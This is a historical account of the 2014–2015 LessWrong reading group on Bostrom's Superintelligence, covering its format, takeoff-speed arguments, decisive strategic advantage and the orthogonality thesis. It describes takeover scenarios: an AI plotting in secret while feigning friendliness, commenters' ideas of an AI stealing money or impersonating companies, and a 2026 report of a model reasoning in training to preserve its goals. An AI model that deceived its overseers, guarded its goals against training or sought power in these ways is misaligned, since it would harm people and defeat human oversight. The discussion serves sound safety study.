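# The LessWrong Superintelligence Reading Group, 2014–2015

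## How the reading group was set up and what a weekly post contained

The Superintelligence reading group was a weekly online discussion of *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that become smarter than people. Katja Grace ran it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, from 15 September 2014 to 30 March 2015 on LessWrong, a public forum on reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Grace was a research assistant at MIRI, according to The Kurzweil Library's notice *Superintelligence reading group* (2014). *Can we build an artificial superintelligence that won't kill us?*, Gizmodo's interview with MIRI's executive director Luke Muehlhauser, describes the institute as a group looking for ways to build friendly smarter-than-human intelligence.

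Bostrom's book came out in Britain on 3 July 2014, according to the EA Forum's entry *Superintelligence (book)*, and in the United States in early September. Its argument follows the order of its subtitle, *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, as Brundage (2015) explained in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He begins with the paths by which one might arrive, including AI written by programmers, computer emulations of human brains and genetic enhancement of people. He then argues that the default result would probably be catastrophic, and ends with strategies for making superintelligence safe. Brundage admired the book but found its last chapters fairly abstract, with few concrete suggestions for acting on the dangers. Bostrom writes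 in the preface that he expects to have made many mistakes.

### The announcement

Grace announced the reading group on LessWrong on 31 August 2014, two weeks before it started. Her post, *Superintelligence reading group* (2014), ended with text from MIRI that also appeared on MIRI's website. The group would cover about half a chapter a week. Each "meeting" was a new LessWrong post, due at 6pm Pacific time every Monday, with discussion in the comments. Readers could sign up for an email alert. Anyone who wanted quick exchanges could join at 6pm, and everyone else could comment whenever they liked.

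MIRI welcomed both newcomers and veterans and promised material ranging from novice to expert level. People who had already read the book could treat the group as a review, while those without time to read it could rely on Grace's summaries and use the page numbers to find passages that interested them.

Grace also invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people interested in doing good as efficiently as possible, but pitched the group differently there. She asked whether they had been meaning to think more carefully about AI risk, and whether the issue deserved the attention it got from many in their movement. She wrote that the group would have an eye to "carefully assessing the argument for doing something about AI". The forum's copy of the MIRI text also included a passage missing from the LessWrong copy, in which MIRI especially encouraged AI researchers and practitioners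 to take part and suggested a pseudonym for anyone who did not want their comments publicly linked to them. The organisers evidently thought some researchers in 2014 might be reluctant to discuss the subject under their own names.

The 6pm Pacific posting time suited California better than Europe, where it was the middle of the night. When Grace asked in the first week how the group should change, one reader requested a better time for Europeans. Another concluded that weekday evenings in the two places do not overlap and proposed posting at 10am Pacific so that Europeans could comment first. Grace kept the evening slot. The threads stayed open, so Europeans missed only the first few hours of each discussion.

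### The parts of a weekly post

The first post, *Superintelligence Reading Group—Section 1* (2014), set the format for later posts. It opened with a reading assignment, which was the foreword and the first 18 pages of chapter 1. Grace told readers that they did not have to read the post in order and could skip to the comments.

Next came a summary in short numbered or bulleted claims, most with page references. The week 1 claims formed two sequences. The first concerned economic history. Growth has sped up enormously and unevenly over human history, perhaps in steps that correspond to farming and industry, so another large change in the growth rate is plausible. Such a change might point to machine intelligence, since it is hard to imagine humans sustaining a vastly faster economy. The second sequence covered AI from the predictions of the 1940s to the neural networks and genetic algorithms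 that had displaced hand-written symbolic rules by about the 1990s.

One reader objected that the post's summary greatly overstated how much Bostrom's case depended on economic growth. Grace apologised for giving that impression. She had meant to present the economic arguments for what they were worth, and pointed out that Bostrom explicitly says they are not central.

Grace's own notes followed the summary, and there were 11 of them in the first week. Some were links, such as demonstrations of the early programs that Bostrom mentions. Others explained a concept from scratch. For example, Bostrom remarks that many neural networks perform "maximum likelihood estimation", which means choosing the hypothesis under which the observed evidence would have been most probable. Grace illustrated this with a message telling you that you have won a car. If you had won, you would almost certainly be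 told, so winning is the maximum likelihood explanation. But it is probably false, because spam is so much more common than winning that most such messages are spam, even though any given spam email has only a small chance of promising a car. Maximum likelihood estimation compares how well each hypothesis predicts the evidence but leaves out how common each situation was to begin with.

Another note extended the summary's growth argument. Grace observed that over the last few thousand years, the world economy's growth rate seems to have risen roughly in proportion to the economy's size. If *Y* is the size of the economy and its growth rate is *kY*, where *k* is a constant, then *dY/dt = kY²*, and *Y* reaches infinity at a finite date, which never happens with ordinary exponential growth. Extrapolating from the thousand years before 1950 puts that date in the late 20th century. Grace concluded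 that the period since 1950 had apparently been strange.

### What "human-level AI" might mean

The most useful note from the first week was about the term "human-level AI", which the group would need constantly. Grace wrote that people use the term in various ways and often ambiguously, so the best she could do was explain how it is unclear.

One ambiguity in the phrase "human-level AI" is cost. It can mean a machine that does tasks as well as a human at any price, or one that does so at the price of a human. The immediate social consequences are very different. A machine that matches an office worker but costs a fortune to run would be a scientific landmark, but it wouldn't compete for the worker's job until it cost about as much as a salary. Comparing two forecasts of human-level AI therefore requires knowing which meaning each forecaster had in mind.

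Grace asked whether a human-level machine must equal people at everything they can be paid for, everything they are good for, or only mental work, and whether mental work includes daydreaming. She also asked which humans, and how many, it had to match. Counting lost jobs does not settle which tasks count. Almost everyone once worked in farming, so by that measure farm machinery reached human level long ago, which is "probably not what we want to point at".

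A machine can also be much better at some skills than others. If "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every mental skill, the first machine to qualify will be far better than people at many of them, because it won't qualify until its weakest skill reaches human level. Grace considered a looser standard, a machine competitive with a human overall, with some superhuman talents and some gaps. But companies already paid more for some machines than for a person, and in that sense a microscope might be superhuman without having the traits at issue, such as agency or a tendency to put people out of work. She settled on "at least as good as a human", but noted that predictions about such a machine might come true before any machine technically qualified.

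Commenters questioned that caveat. One argued that human skills are the wrong checklist for danger, because a system quite deficient by human standards could be extremely dangerous, while a lone genius with few resources is not. Another agreed that human-level ability was not necessary for concern but thought it sufficient, since even one very capable human with completely alien values would make the world slightly worse in everyone else's view. A third, following the philosopher David Chalmers, wanted to drop the human comparison and ask about any cognitive capacity that can amplify itself. The objection to the checklist seems right if the aim is to spot dangerous systems. But the group still needed some threshold to date a forecast, and Grace's note at least made the choice of threshold explicit.

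### Research questions and discussion

Each post then listed "in-depth investigations", which were questions for readers who wanted to do their own research. The three in the first week were how investment in AI had changed over time, what progress in AI looks like in detail, and what economic models imply about the effects of human-level AI. Grace linked to earlier work on them and offered to suggest next steps on the second question to anyone who asked.

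At the end of the post, Grace listed the reading for the following Monday, which was the rest of chapter 1 and Muehlhauser's essay *When Will AI Be Created?* She also reminded readers that discussion was the most important part of the group.

She started that discussion herself by posting questions as separate comments, so that each had its own thread of replies. Some questions were about the argument. In week 1 she cited a remark by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, quoted by Bostrom, that AI had mastered most of what requires "thinking" but little of what people and animals do without thinking. She asked whether theorising about the world or starting a company would come easily to machines, as chess had, once they acquired vision and common sense. Other questions needed no expertise, such as whether the reading had changed anyone's mind. Nobody answered that one at first. A participant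 called this a shame and "perhaps slightly damning", then went back through the chapter and listed three things learned from it.

### How the format changed

The posts for weeks 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 had no section for people who disagreed with Bostrom. By week 7, on 27 October, Grace had added one between the summary and her notes, under the heading "Another view". Paul Christiano wrote a guest piece for that post, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), in which he doubted that a small group with advanced AI would outcompete the rest of the world.

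Some later posts quoted criticism published elsewhere. In *Superintelligence 8* (2014), Grace quoted a review of the book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who denied that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. The last week's post, *Superintelligence 29* (2015), included a long passage from a press interview with Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, who saw no reason to work on the problem yet. Including critics made the posts more than a companion to the book, since readers could now find an informed objection without opening the comments. The quality of the criticism depended on what Grace could find or commission in a given week. Christiano answered Bostrom's chapter directly and then defended his view in the thread, while Ng was speaking to a journalist about AI fears in general.

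The research questions changed too. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (2014) had ten. Grace credited some of the questions in that post and in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014) to a list by Muehlhauser. By week 8 she described the questions as "almost entirely taken from" that list and said she had not looked into them further.

AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects*, which came out of a workshop in January 2015, describes Muehlhauser's list as research questions on "superintelligence strategy". AI Impacts is a research project on the future of AI, and Grace was involved with it by the end of the series. The questions in the week 8 post give a fair idea of the list's range, from how to measure nonhuman intelligence to how much of the reachable universe a civilisation with advanced AI could use.

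Some entries came with project guides. Week 8 linked to *Project guide: Concrete AI paths to influence*, which Grace and Muehlhauser wrote before Bostrom's book came out. The task was to list specific ways an AI that outperformed humans in every cognitive job might gain influence over world affairs. A researcher would collect ideas from an earlier LessWrong thread, fiction and people who had studied the question, then test their plausibility and work out details. Before writing anything up, the researcher was to check that no idea was hazardous to publish, for instance because it was destructive, not obvious and feasible without a superintelligence. The guide also listed journals that might publish the result. Grace and Muehlhauser hoped that concrete scenarios would help people prevent such takeovers and would persuade more people to take the risk seriously.

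A companion guide by House and Muehlhauser, *Project guide: How IQ predicts metacognition and philosophical success*, shows how rough these proposals could be. It starts with the worry that raising people's IQ without also improving how they monitor their own thinking might speed up AI more than it speeds up AI safety work. The psychological half is an ordinary study with tests and participants. For the philosophical half, the researcher must first decide which philosophical positions are correct, with atheism offered as a possible example, and then see whether high IQ predicts holding them, so any finding would be only as reliable as that first decision. Both guides open with an admission that their authors had no strong reasons to think these were the best methods.

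### The schedule and the reading guides

Grace took the weekly topics from a preliminary reading guide that MIRI had produced. LessWrong's *Reading Group* page uses universal time, which dates every post to a Tuesday. The dates below are in Pacific time.

| Week | Date | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 Sep 2014 | Past developments and present capabilities |
| 2 | 22 Sep | Forecasting AI |
| 3 | 29 Sep | AI and uploads |
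| 4 | 6 Oct | Biological cognition, brain–computer interfaces, organizations |
| 5 | 13 Oct | Forms of superintelligence |
| 6 | 20 Oct | Intelligence explosion kinetics |
| 7 | 27 Oct | Decisive strategic advantage |
| 8 | 3 Nov | Cognitive superpowers |
| 9 | 10 Nov | The orthogonality of intelligence and goals |
| 10 | 17 Nov | Instrumentally convergent goals |
| 11 | 24 Nov | The treacherous turn |
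| 12 | 1 Dec | Malignant failure modes |
| 13 | 8 Dec | Capability control methods |
| 14 | 15 Dec | Motivation selection methods |
| 15 | 22 Dec | Oracles, genies and sovereigns |
| 16 | 29 Dec | Tool AIs |
| 17 | 5 Jan 2015 | Multipolar scenarios |
| 18 | 12 Jan | Life in an algorithmic economy |
| 19 | 19 Jan | Post-transition formation of a singleton |
| 20 | 26 Jan | The value-loading problem |
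| 21 | 2 Feb | Value learning |
| 22 | 9 Feb | Emulation modulation and institution design |
| 23 | 16 Feb | Coherent extrapolated volition |
| 24 | 23 Feb | Morality models and "do what I mean" |
| 25 | 2 Mar | Components list for acquiring values |
| 26 | 9 Mar | Science and technology strategy |
| 27 | 16 Mar | Pathways and enablers |
| 28 | 23 Mar | Collaboration |
| 29 | 30 Mar | Crunch time |

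Grace posted every Monday for 29 weeks, including the Mondays just before Christmas and New Year. The longest delay was on 5 January, when the post appeared nearly five hours late. The group averaged about the promised half a chapter a week over the book's 15 chapters, although chapters 5, 6 and 15 each got a single week.

MIRI's preliminary guide listed 30 sections, but the group reached the end of the book after 29. In her last post, Grace called the remaining one "a mysterious 30th section" and did not explain it.

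Grace said in the announcement that her notes would be source material for a final reading guide, which might also include readers' comments, with their permission. No copy of the guide has surfaced, and her last post does not mention it. In that post, she referred readers to a summary by Amanda House, Muehlhauser's co-author on the IQ project, for a review of the whole book. MIRI may have dropped the plan, or finished a guide that has since disappeared. The notes survive in the 29 posts for which Grace wrote them.

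## September and October 2014: how AI might arrive and how fast

The first seven weeks covered Bostrom's first five chapters, on how machine intelligence might arrive, how quickly it might become superintelligent and whether one project might end up in control. Weeks 1 and 2 dealt with timing. The week 1 argument from economic growth doesn't establish when growth might jump again or that AI would cause the jump. Bostrom turned to surveys of AI experts for dates. Their combined median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. He thought the experts put too little probability on later dates.

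Weeks 3 and 4 covered the possible routes to superintelligence. Bostrom considered AI software, brain emulation, genetic enhancement, brain–computer interfaces and better-organised groups of people. Having several routes makes it more likely that at least one will work, though some look much slower than others.

### Whether more minds make more discoveries

In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace summarised Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. The collective form led to an argument about science.

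The commenter PhilGoetz observed that ancient Athens had perhaps a few hundred intellectuals and still produced Aristotle. Using four lists of significant advances, PhilGoetz had found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of journals rose by about the same factor, and PhilGoetz guessed that the number of scientists did too. If so, the total number of recognised advances stayed roughly constant as the number of scientists grew. PhilGoetz blamed the way science is organised, arguing that scientists can read only so many papers, so most of what a large field produces goes unnoticed.

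Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easiest discoveries. One commenter, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that the experiment that won a Nobel Prize involved putting graphene on a surface and attaching a few wires. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking several perfectly clean sheets, placing wires at exact points and then destroying the surface underneath. PhilGoetz's account seemed to imply that science could be cut back to its size in the 1700s without affecting progress, and the same commenter doubted this.

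PhilGoetz's data could not settle the matter. They showed output per scientist falling, but that could be because large fields are badly coordinated, the remaining problems are harder, bureaucracy has made scientists timid, or people are slow to recognise recent genius. The lists may also mislead, because if their compilers pick a few top discoveries from each generation, the total will stay flat however much other work was done. PhilGoetz offered to email a draft of the analysis but had not put it online.

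The argument is relevant to AI because software is easy to copy. Once one machine can do research, its owners can run many copies, and the value of those copies depends on how much each extra researcher adds.

### The takeoff equation

*Superintelligence 6* took up the speed of takeoff, the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he could not exclude a slow one. His model is:

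*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the effort applied to making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. Bostrom rates the recalcitrance of organisations as high, because a vast amount of effort makes the world only a couple of percent more productive each year. The recalcitrance of AI software might be very low if only one insight is missing and everything else is ready.

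The equation's predictions depend on how optimization power and recalcitrance change. Let *I* be the system's intelligence, and suppose the system does all the work of improving itself, so optimization power is proportional to *I*. If recalcitrance is constant, *dI/dt = kI*, where *k* is a constant. The solution is exponential growth, *I = I₀e^(kt)*, where *I₀* is the starting level. A system that starts out growing at 10% a year keeps doubling about every seven years.

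Now suppose that recalcitrance falls as the system gets smarter, in proportion to 1/*I*. Then *dI/dt = kI²*, and the solution is *I = I₀/(1 − kI₀t)*, which reaches infinity at time 1/(*kI₀*). With the same 10% starting rate, the first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third fifteen months, and infinitely many doublings fit within ten years. Grace had fitted this equation to the world economy in week 1. No real system becomes infinitely intelligent, so growth must stop following the equation before the ten years are up.

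Grace treated the takeoff equation as true by definition, which makes it fairly uninformative until someone says how to measure its terms. One commenter asked why Bostrom divided effort by difficulty when he had said only that more effort speeds progress and more difficulty slows it. Another asked how to measure intelligence, and whether a computer that calculates twice as many square roots is twice as smart. The choice of scale matters because growth that is exponential on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one.

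### Grace's reconstruction of the argument

Grace called the case for a relatively fast takeoff one of the most controversial arguments in the book and set it out in ten steps. The argument relies on crossover, the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. She marked the chapter's unstated assumptions in colour. These appear to be steps 4, 5 and 8, which have no page reference and do not follow from other steps.

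| Step | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance | Definition |
| 2 | Recalcitrance will probably fall or hold steady once AI reaches human level | Pages 68–73 |
| 3 | People will put more effort into AI research after that point | Pages 73–77 |
| 4 | The ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance will stay about as high for some time before crossover | Grace's assumption |
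| 5 | Either that high ratio will cause explosive growth before crossover, or crossover is near | Grace's assumption |
| 6 | Human-level AI will get to crossover in minutes to years | Steps 1–5 |
| 7 | After crossover, optimization power will rise ever faster as the AI's abilities grow | Page 74 |
| 8 | Recalcitrance will not rise much between crossover and superintelligence | Grace's assumption |
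| 9 | An AI at crossover will become superintelligent in minutes to years | Steps 7 and 8 |
| 10 | Human-level AI will therefore probably become superintelligent in minutes to years | Steps 6 and 9 |

Grace did not think the argument held, and invited readers to tell her if she had presented it unfairly. She considered step 5 the most controversial. Most of the long "Foom" debate over fast takeoff between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had been about that step's two halves. The technology writer Kevin Kelly objected to the same step for another reason. He thought faster thinking would not speed up progress much, because slower processes such as experiments would soon hold it back.

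Grace's own objection was that more money and attention would certainly increase the effort going into an AI project, but this happens to projects all the time without an explosion. The second half of step 5 requires the project to grow until it rivals the rest of the world as a source of useful inputs. That would take either an extraordinary increase in effort or an unusually close crossover, and Bostrom gave no numbers for either. Grace concluded that his case was insufficient, though she said she was not calling his conclusion false. Step 8 also looks weak after week 5, because the low-hanging fruit reply implies that recalcitrance rises as research advances.

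### Gains that might already be gone

Bostrom expected low recalcitrance at human level partly because an AI could quickly read everything on the internet and its owners could buy it more hardware. Grace asked why nobody would have done this earlier. A machine doesn't have to equal a person to benefit from reading or extra processors, so developers would probably use up both on the way to human level. Her point about reading has since held up, because developers trained language models on much of the public internet well before the models could match people at most work.

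One commenter replied that weaker machines might be unable to read at all, so the ability would arrive suddenly, but conceded that the sudden jump would itself need explaining. The commenter also suggested that a human-level AI could earn or steal money to buy resources, which would help a few people in a basement much more than a well-funded government project.

Someone else argued that the timing didn't matter, because a machine with enormous speed and memory would be superhuman overall as soon as its reasoning matched a person's. That may be true of the machine's starting point, but it doesn't show how fast the machine would improve afterwards.

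In the most detailed reply, a commenter estimated that an AI could become a million times more powerful within two years without improving itself, with a thousandfold gain from more hardware and another from better code. When a reader asked why developers would not have made these gains earlier, the commenter answered that programmers usually get something working before they make it fast, and recalled database queries that had gone from impossibly slow to a few seconds. The commenter allowed that a system built from mature parts might have no room for such gains. That exception is important because companies have good reason to make their products efficient before they reach human level.

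### Crossover at Google

Grace illustrated crossover by imagining that Google made its search engine 10% faster. Google's employees might spend a couple of minutes a day on searches, or 0.5% of their working time. They would save a tenth of that, 0.05%, and so make their next improvements 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products instead helped with everything its employees did, from organising their thoughts to driving them to work, and all the products became 10% better at once, the next round of improvements might go almost 1.1 times as fast.

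The strength of the feedback is the improvement multiplied by the share of the company's work that it affects. If every round brought the same gain, Google would need about 1,400 rounds to double its speed through search alone. With a 10% gain across all work, it would need between seven and eight rounds. Grace thought Google would have reached crossover in this second case, but found it hard to picture even then.

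She also modelled two projects that each began at a tenth the size of the world and grew at the same initial pace. The project that supplied all its own inputs exploded far sooner than the one that depended on outside help, which did not reach crossover until it was as large as the world. Rapid growth therefore isn't enough, since a huge project might still get most of its ideas and supplies by trading with everyone else.

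### A check on research funding

Step 3 of the reconstruction assumes that AI will attract more effort, and Bostrom's argument works only if that effort speeds up progress. Grace looked for evidence in renewable energy, which she chose before seeing the results, partly because she expected its funding to have been unstable. Funding in OECD countries rose steeply around 1980, after the 1979 oil crisis and President Carter's energy policies. But the measures of progress she found showed surprisingly little relation to funding, and some of their trend lines were "shockingly straight".

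Grace compared graphs by eye for only one technology, and acknowledged that she had looked no further. Readers cautioned that money spent on an immature technology may take years to show results, that new scientists need training, and that the database behind the graphs had received no new data since 2010. One commenter gave genome sequencing as a counterexample, since its costs fell sharply after the Human Genome Project increased funding. The check shows that a surge in funding need not visibly speed up progress, but it doesn't establish the average effect of funding.

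### Whether one project could take over

In week 7, the group considered whether a fast takeoff would let one project gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Bostrom noted that leading projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of their followers. If takeoff takes less time than that, the leader may finish before anyone else begins. A rival that starts soon after the leader could still be far behind when the leader becomes superintelligent.

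JoshuaFox, commenting on Grace's post, proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas as a precedent. He argued that a few hundred men with superior technology defeated an empire, and that luck was unlikely to explain it because both Cortés and Pizarro did it. SteveG objected that the Spaniards also took leaders hostage and brought diseases to which only they were immune. Another reader added that many local rebels fought on their side. JoshuaFox replied that hostage-taking and alliances were among the methods by which a few hundred men beat millions, a view that Daniel Kokotajlo defended in the thread years later. The example shows that a small force can win without a large economy. It is weaker evidence about technology, because disease and local allies contributed so much to the Spanish victories.

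In his guest piece, Christiano approached the question through economics. New technologies usually spread because their owners earn more by selling or leasing them widely than by hoarding them. A small group with better tools will also do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the tools make up for its size. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Multiplying the budget by 10,000 gives $10 trillion, about an eighth of the world's annual output at the time.

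The commenter diegocaleiro thought this requirement was too strong, because a project need not control half the world economy if it can overpower a well-chosen part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. It could also steal wealth faster than the world economy grew.

Christiano answered that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with a modest share of world output, and a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He argued that theft works only for someone who is better at it than everyone else, and he thought AI was better suited to production than to war. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to rob the world without serious consequences. But if AI research suddenly became the most important resource, he thought a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%, provided that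 others had not seen the change coming.

In reply, diegocaleiro suggested that an AI could impersonate companies or disrupt its opponents' ability to cooperate. By then the two agreed that a sudden, surprising jump would be dangerous but disagreed about how likely one was, which brought them back to the previous week's question about the speed of takeoff.

### AI's part in AI research in 2026

Grace had asked readers which projects were closest to crossover. AI companies are now the obvious candidates because they use their own models to build new ones. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

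The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explained how Anthropic got the 26% figure. The company drew up about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude judge how much of each kind of work AI did. "Leading" means that AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. The share of work AI led had been under 1% in February. By August, AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

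Grace did not ask about the share of tasks. Claude might lead a quarter of the work but contribute much less than a quarter of the progress if people still make the decisions on which the rest depends. It could also contribute more. Claude was also the judge, which is another reason to treat 26% as a rough number.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) described a case nearer to crossover. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

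These figures allow a crude estimate. If progress has risen from one unit a year to two, and AI gets 80% of the credit for the increase, then AI accounts for 0.8 units, or 40% of the total. That would put Anthropic slightly short of crossover. But METR's estimate of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, so AI's share could be anywhere from 7% to 52%. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates the earlier pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and that pace may also have included some help from AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

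Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold close to crossover. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says it is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly responsible for the difference. On the same crude accounting, AI would then supply half of all progress. Cotra thinks that Anthropic has already passed the threshold, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

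*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a later METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), concerns what public models can do. It updates a plot in which the length of tasks that leading models could complete, measured by how long people took, had doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Such gaps could matter a great deal for takeoff, because if people still had to do a tenth of the work unaided, making the rest instantaneous would speed up research only tenfold.

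Grace had also suggested that someone model the intelligence explosion more precisely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research group Forethought, examines models in which *dA/dt = kA^r*, where *A* is a measure of AI capability. Growth is exponential if *r* is 1 and reaches infinity in finite time if *r* is greater than 1. When *A* stands for the efficiency of AI software and computing power is fixed, *r = 1 + λ − β*. Here *λ* is how much extra researchers help and *β* is how quickly new ideas get harder to find, so growth explodes only if *λ* exceeds *β*. In the week 5 dispute, PhilGoetz's reading of the data implies a *λ* near zero, while the low-hanging fruit reply implies a large *β*.

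*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates feedback through software from feedback through chip design and chip production. A company could therefore reach crossover in software while still depending on the rest of the world for its chips.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds a condition that the 2014 equation leaves out. Growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. If a company always needed three months to build its next model, its growth would never reach infinity in finite time as it does in the equation, even if each model brought enormous gains.

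## November 2014 to March 2015: AI goals, human values and what to do

A superintelligent machine would be dangerous if it could overpower people and its goals gave it a reason to. The group turned to these two conditions in November 2014, after seven weeks on how and when such a machine might arrive. Later weeks covered a world shared by many AIs, the values people should give them, and what to do in the meantime.

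### What a superintelligence could do

Bostrom's sixth chapter lists six "cognitive superpowers": improving one's own intelligence, planning, social manipulation, hacking, inventing technology and making money. An AI has one of these superpowers only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation in that area. It doesn't need to start with all six, since an AI that was very good at AI research could give itself social skills.

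In *Superintelligence 8*, Grace summarised Bostrom's takeover story in four stages. First, researchers build an AI that gets steadily better at improving itself. Second, the AI becomes the main source of its own progress and acquires whatever superpowers it lacks. Third, it plans in secret while pretending to be friendly. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. A takeover could give it control of vast resources. Bostrom estimated that the matter and energy within reach of a spacefaring civilisation could support at least 10^85 computational operations, or 10^58 emulated human lives.

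Ernest Davis, the critic Grace quoted that week, argued that brains grew far more before humans appeared than afterwards, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom compared a superintelligence and a person to a person and a mouse, but Davis asked whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, MIRI replied that Bostrom cares about intelligence as the ability to solve practical problems and shape the future, so any kind that brings no power matters less. This reply clarifies what Bostrom means by intelligence but doesn't show how much power a given improvement would bring.

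Bostrom had traced human dominance to a slight improvement in mental abilities that let people pass on culture. A commenter raised a related problem, asking why he credited general intelligence rather than a narrower ability to store and communicate information. One reader replied that people 20,000 years ago were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to people with modern technology, so accumulated knowledge accounted for most of human power. Another pointed out that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Both may be right, if intelligence let people accumulate knowledge and that knowledge then produced most of their power. An AI that could read what people have written would not have to accumulate that knowledge from scratch.

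Readers in the thread also discussed policy. One wanted an international treaty like those on nuclear weapons and land mines. Another replied that AI research needs only computers and a group of researchers who can hide in a basement, and that a government's obvious move would be to campaign for a ban while funding a secret project. This commenter thought it might even be best if large states kept ignoring superintelligence, because taking it seriously could start an arms race. A third thought the whole subject was neglected, and argued that cooperation might be hard, but so was the alternative of building a safe AI before anyone else built a powerful one.

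### Whether intelligence brings good goals

Week 9 covered the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The standard example is a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an agent with desires about its own intelligence might change it. He also thought people could often predict a machine's motives from what its designers intended.

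For *Superintelligence 9*, Grace chose an objection set out by the philosopher John Danaher. If some true beliefs, including moral ones, motivate anyone who holds them, and more intelligent agents hold more true beliefs, then a superintelligence would learn what is right and want to do it. Bostrom had three replies. The machine's final goals might be strong enough to override such beliefs, it might be excellent at getting what it wants without acquiring them, or it might have nothing that works like a belief or desire. Danaher thought a committed believer in moral facts would reject the first reply, but found the second harder to defeat. He concluded that people should act as if the thesis were true, given what was at stake.

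One reader thought the thesis could be refuted with much less than Danaher's objection, since it would be enough for there to be some chance that final goals change as intelligence rises. Someone replied that the thesis matters because it warns people not to rely on intelligence to produce morality, and that even a 50% chance that it is true should lead to much the same precautions as a proof. This seems right, and it means critics have to show that the thesis is very improbable before their criticism changes what anyone should do.

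Grace suggested another connection between intelligence and goals. An agent with a more detailed model of the world tends to see more useful ways to act, and it can hold preferences that would make no sense in a simpler model. On this view, greater intelligence widens the range of goals an agent can have but doesn't push it towards good ones.

The thread's longest argument was about whether a machine would keep its goals as it improved. One commenter imagined a person of very limited intellect, who wants little beyond food, sex, sleep and freedom from pain, magically becoming a genius. The commenter argued that this person would surely start to want other things. An opponent replied that an agent has a reason to refuse any change that would stop it wanting what it wants now, but then narrowed the claim to AIs able to improve themselves without disturbing their goals.

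The best objection in the thread began from the same difficulty. Its author accepted that a mind could briefly combine any goal with any level of intelligence, but argued that the usual case for AI being dangerous requires an arbitrary goal to survive a long series of self-improvements. An agent may want to preserve its goal and still be unable to, because the less intelligent version has to predict what its more intelligent successor will do.

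The objector cited a mathematical form of the problem, in which an AI called Lucy changes itself only when it can prove that the change is good. To approve a successor that reasons by the same formal rules, Lucy must trust that whatever those rules prove is true. No consistent system of the relevant kind can prove this about itself, so Lucy would have trouble approving any successor that didn't use weaker rules. The objector concluded that an AI that insisted on stable goals would probably never become smart enough to be dangerous, and that one with drifting goals might want paperclips only briefly and could buy some.

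The objection weakens the prediction that a machine will pursue one arbitrary goal forever, but it still leaves plenty of reasons to worry. Another commenter observed that an AI that drifts into wanting paperclips is about as bad as one built to want them. The objector also expected drifting goals to settle on survival and reproduction, which would make AIs compete with people for resources.

Research on real models has since provided some evidence about the motive to preserve goals, though not about the ability to do so. Apollo Research (2026), a safety lab, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its behaviour in training will affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, and Apollo warned that the same reasoning could protect bad goals.

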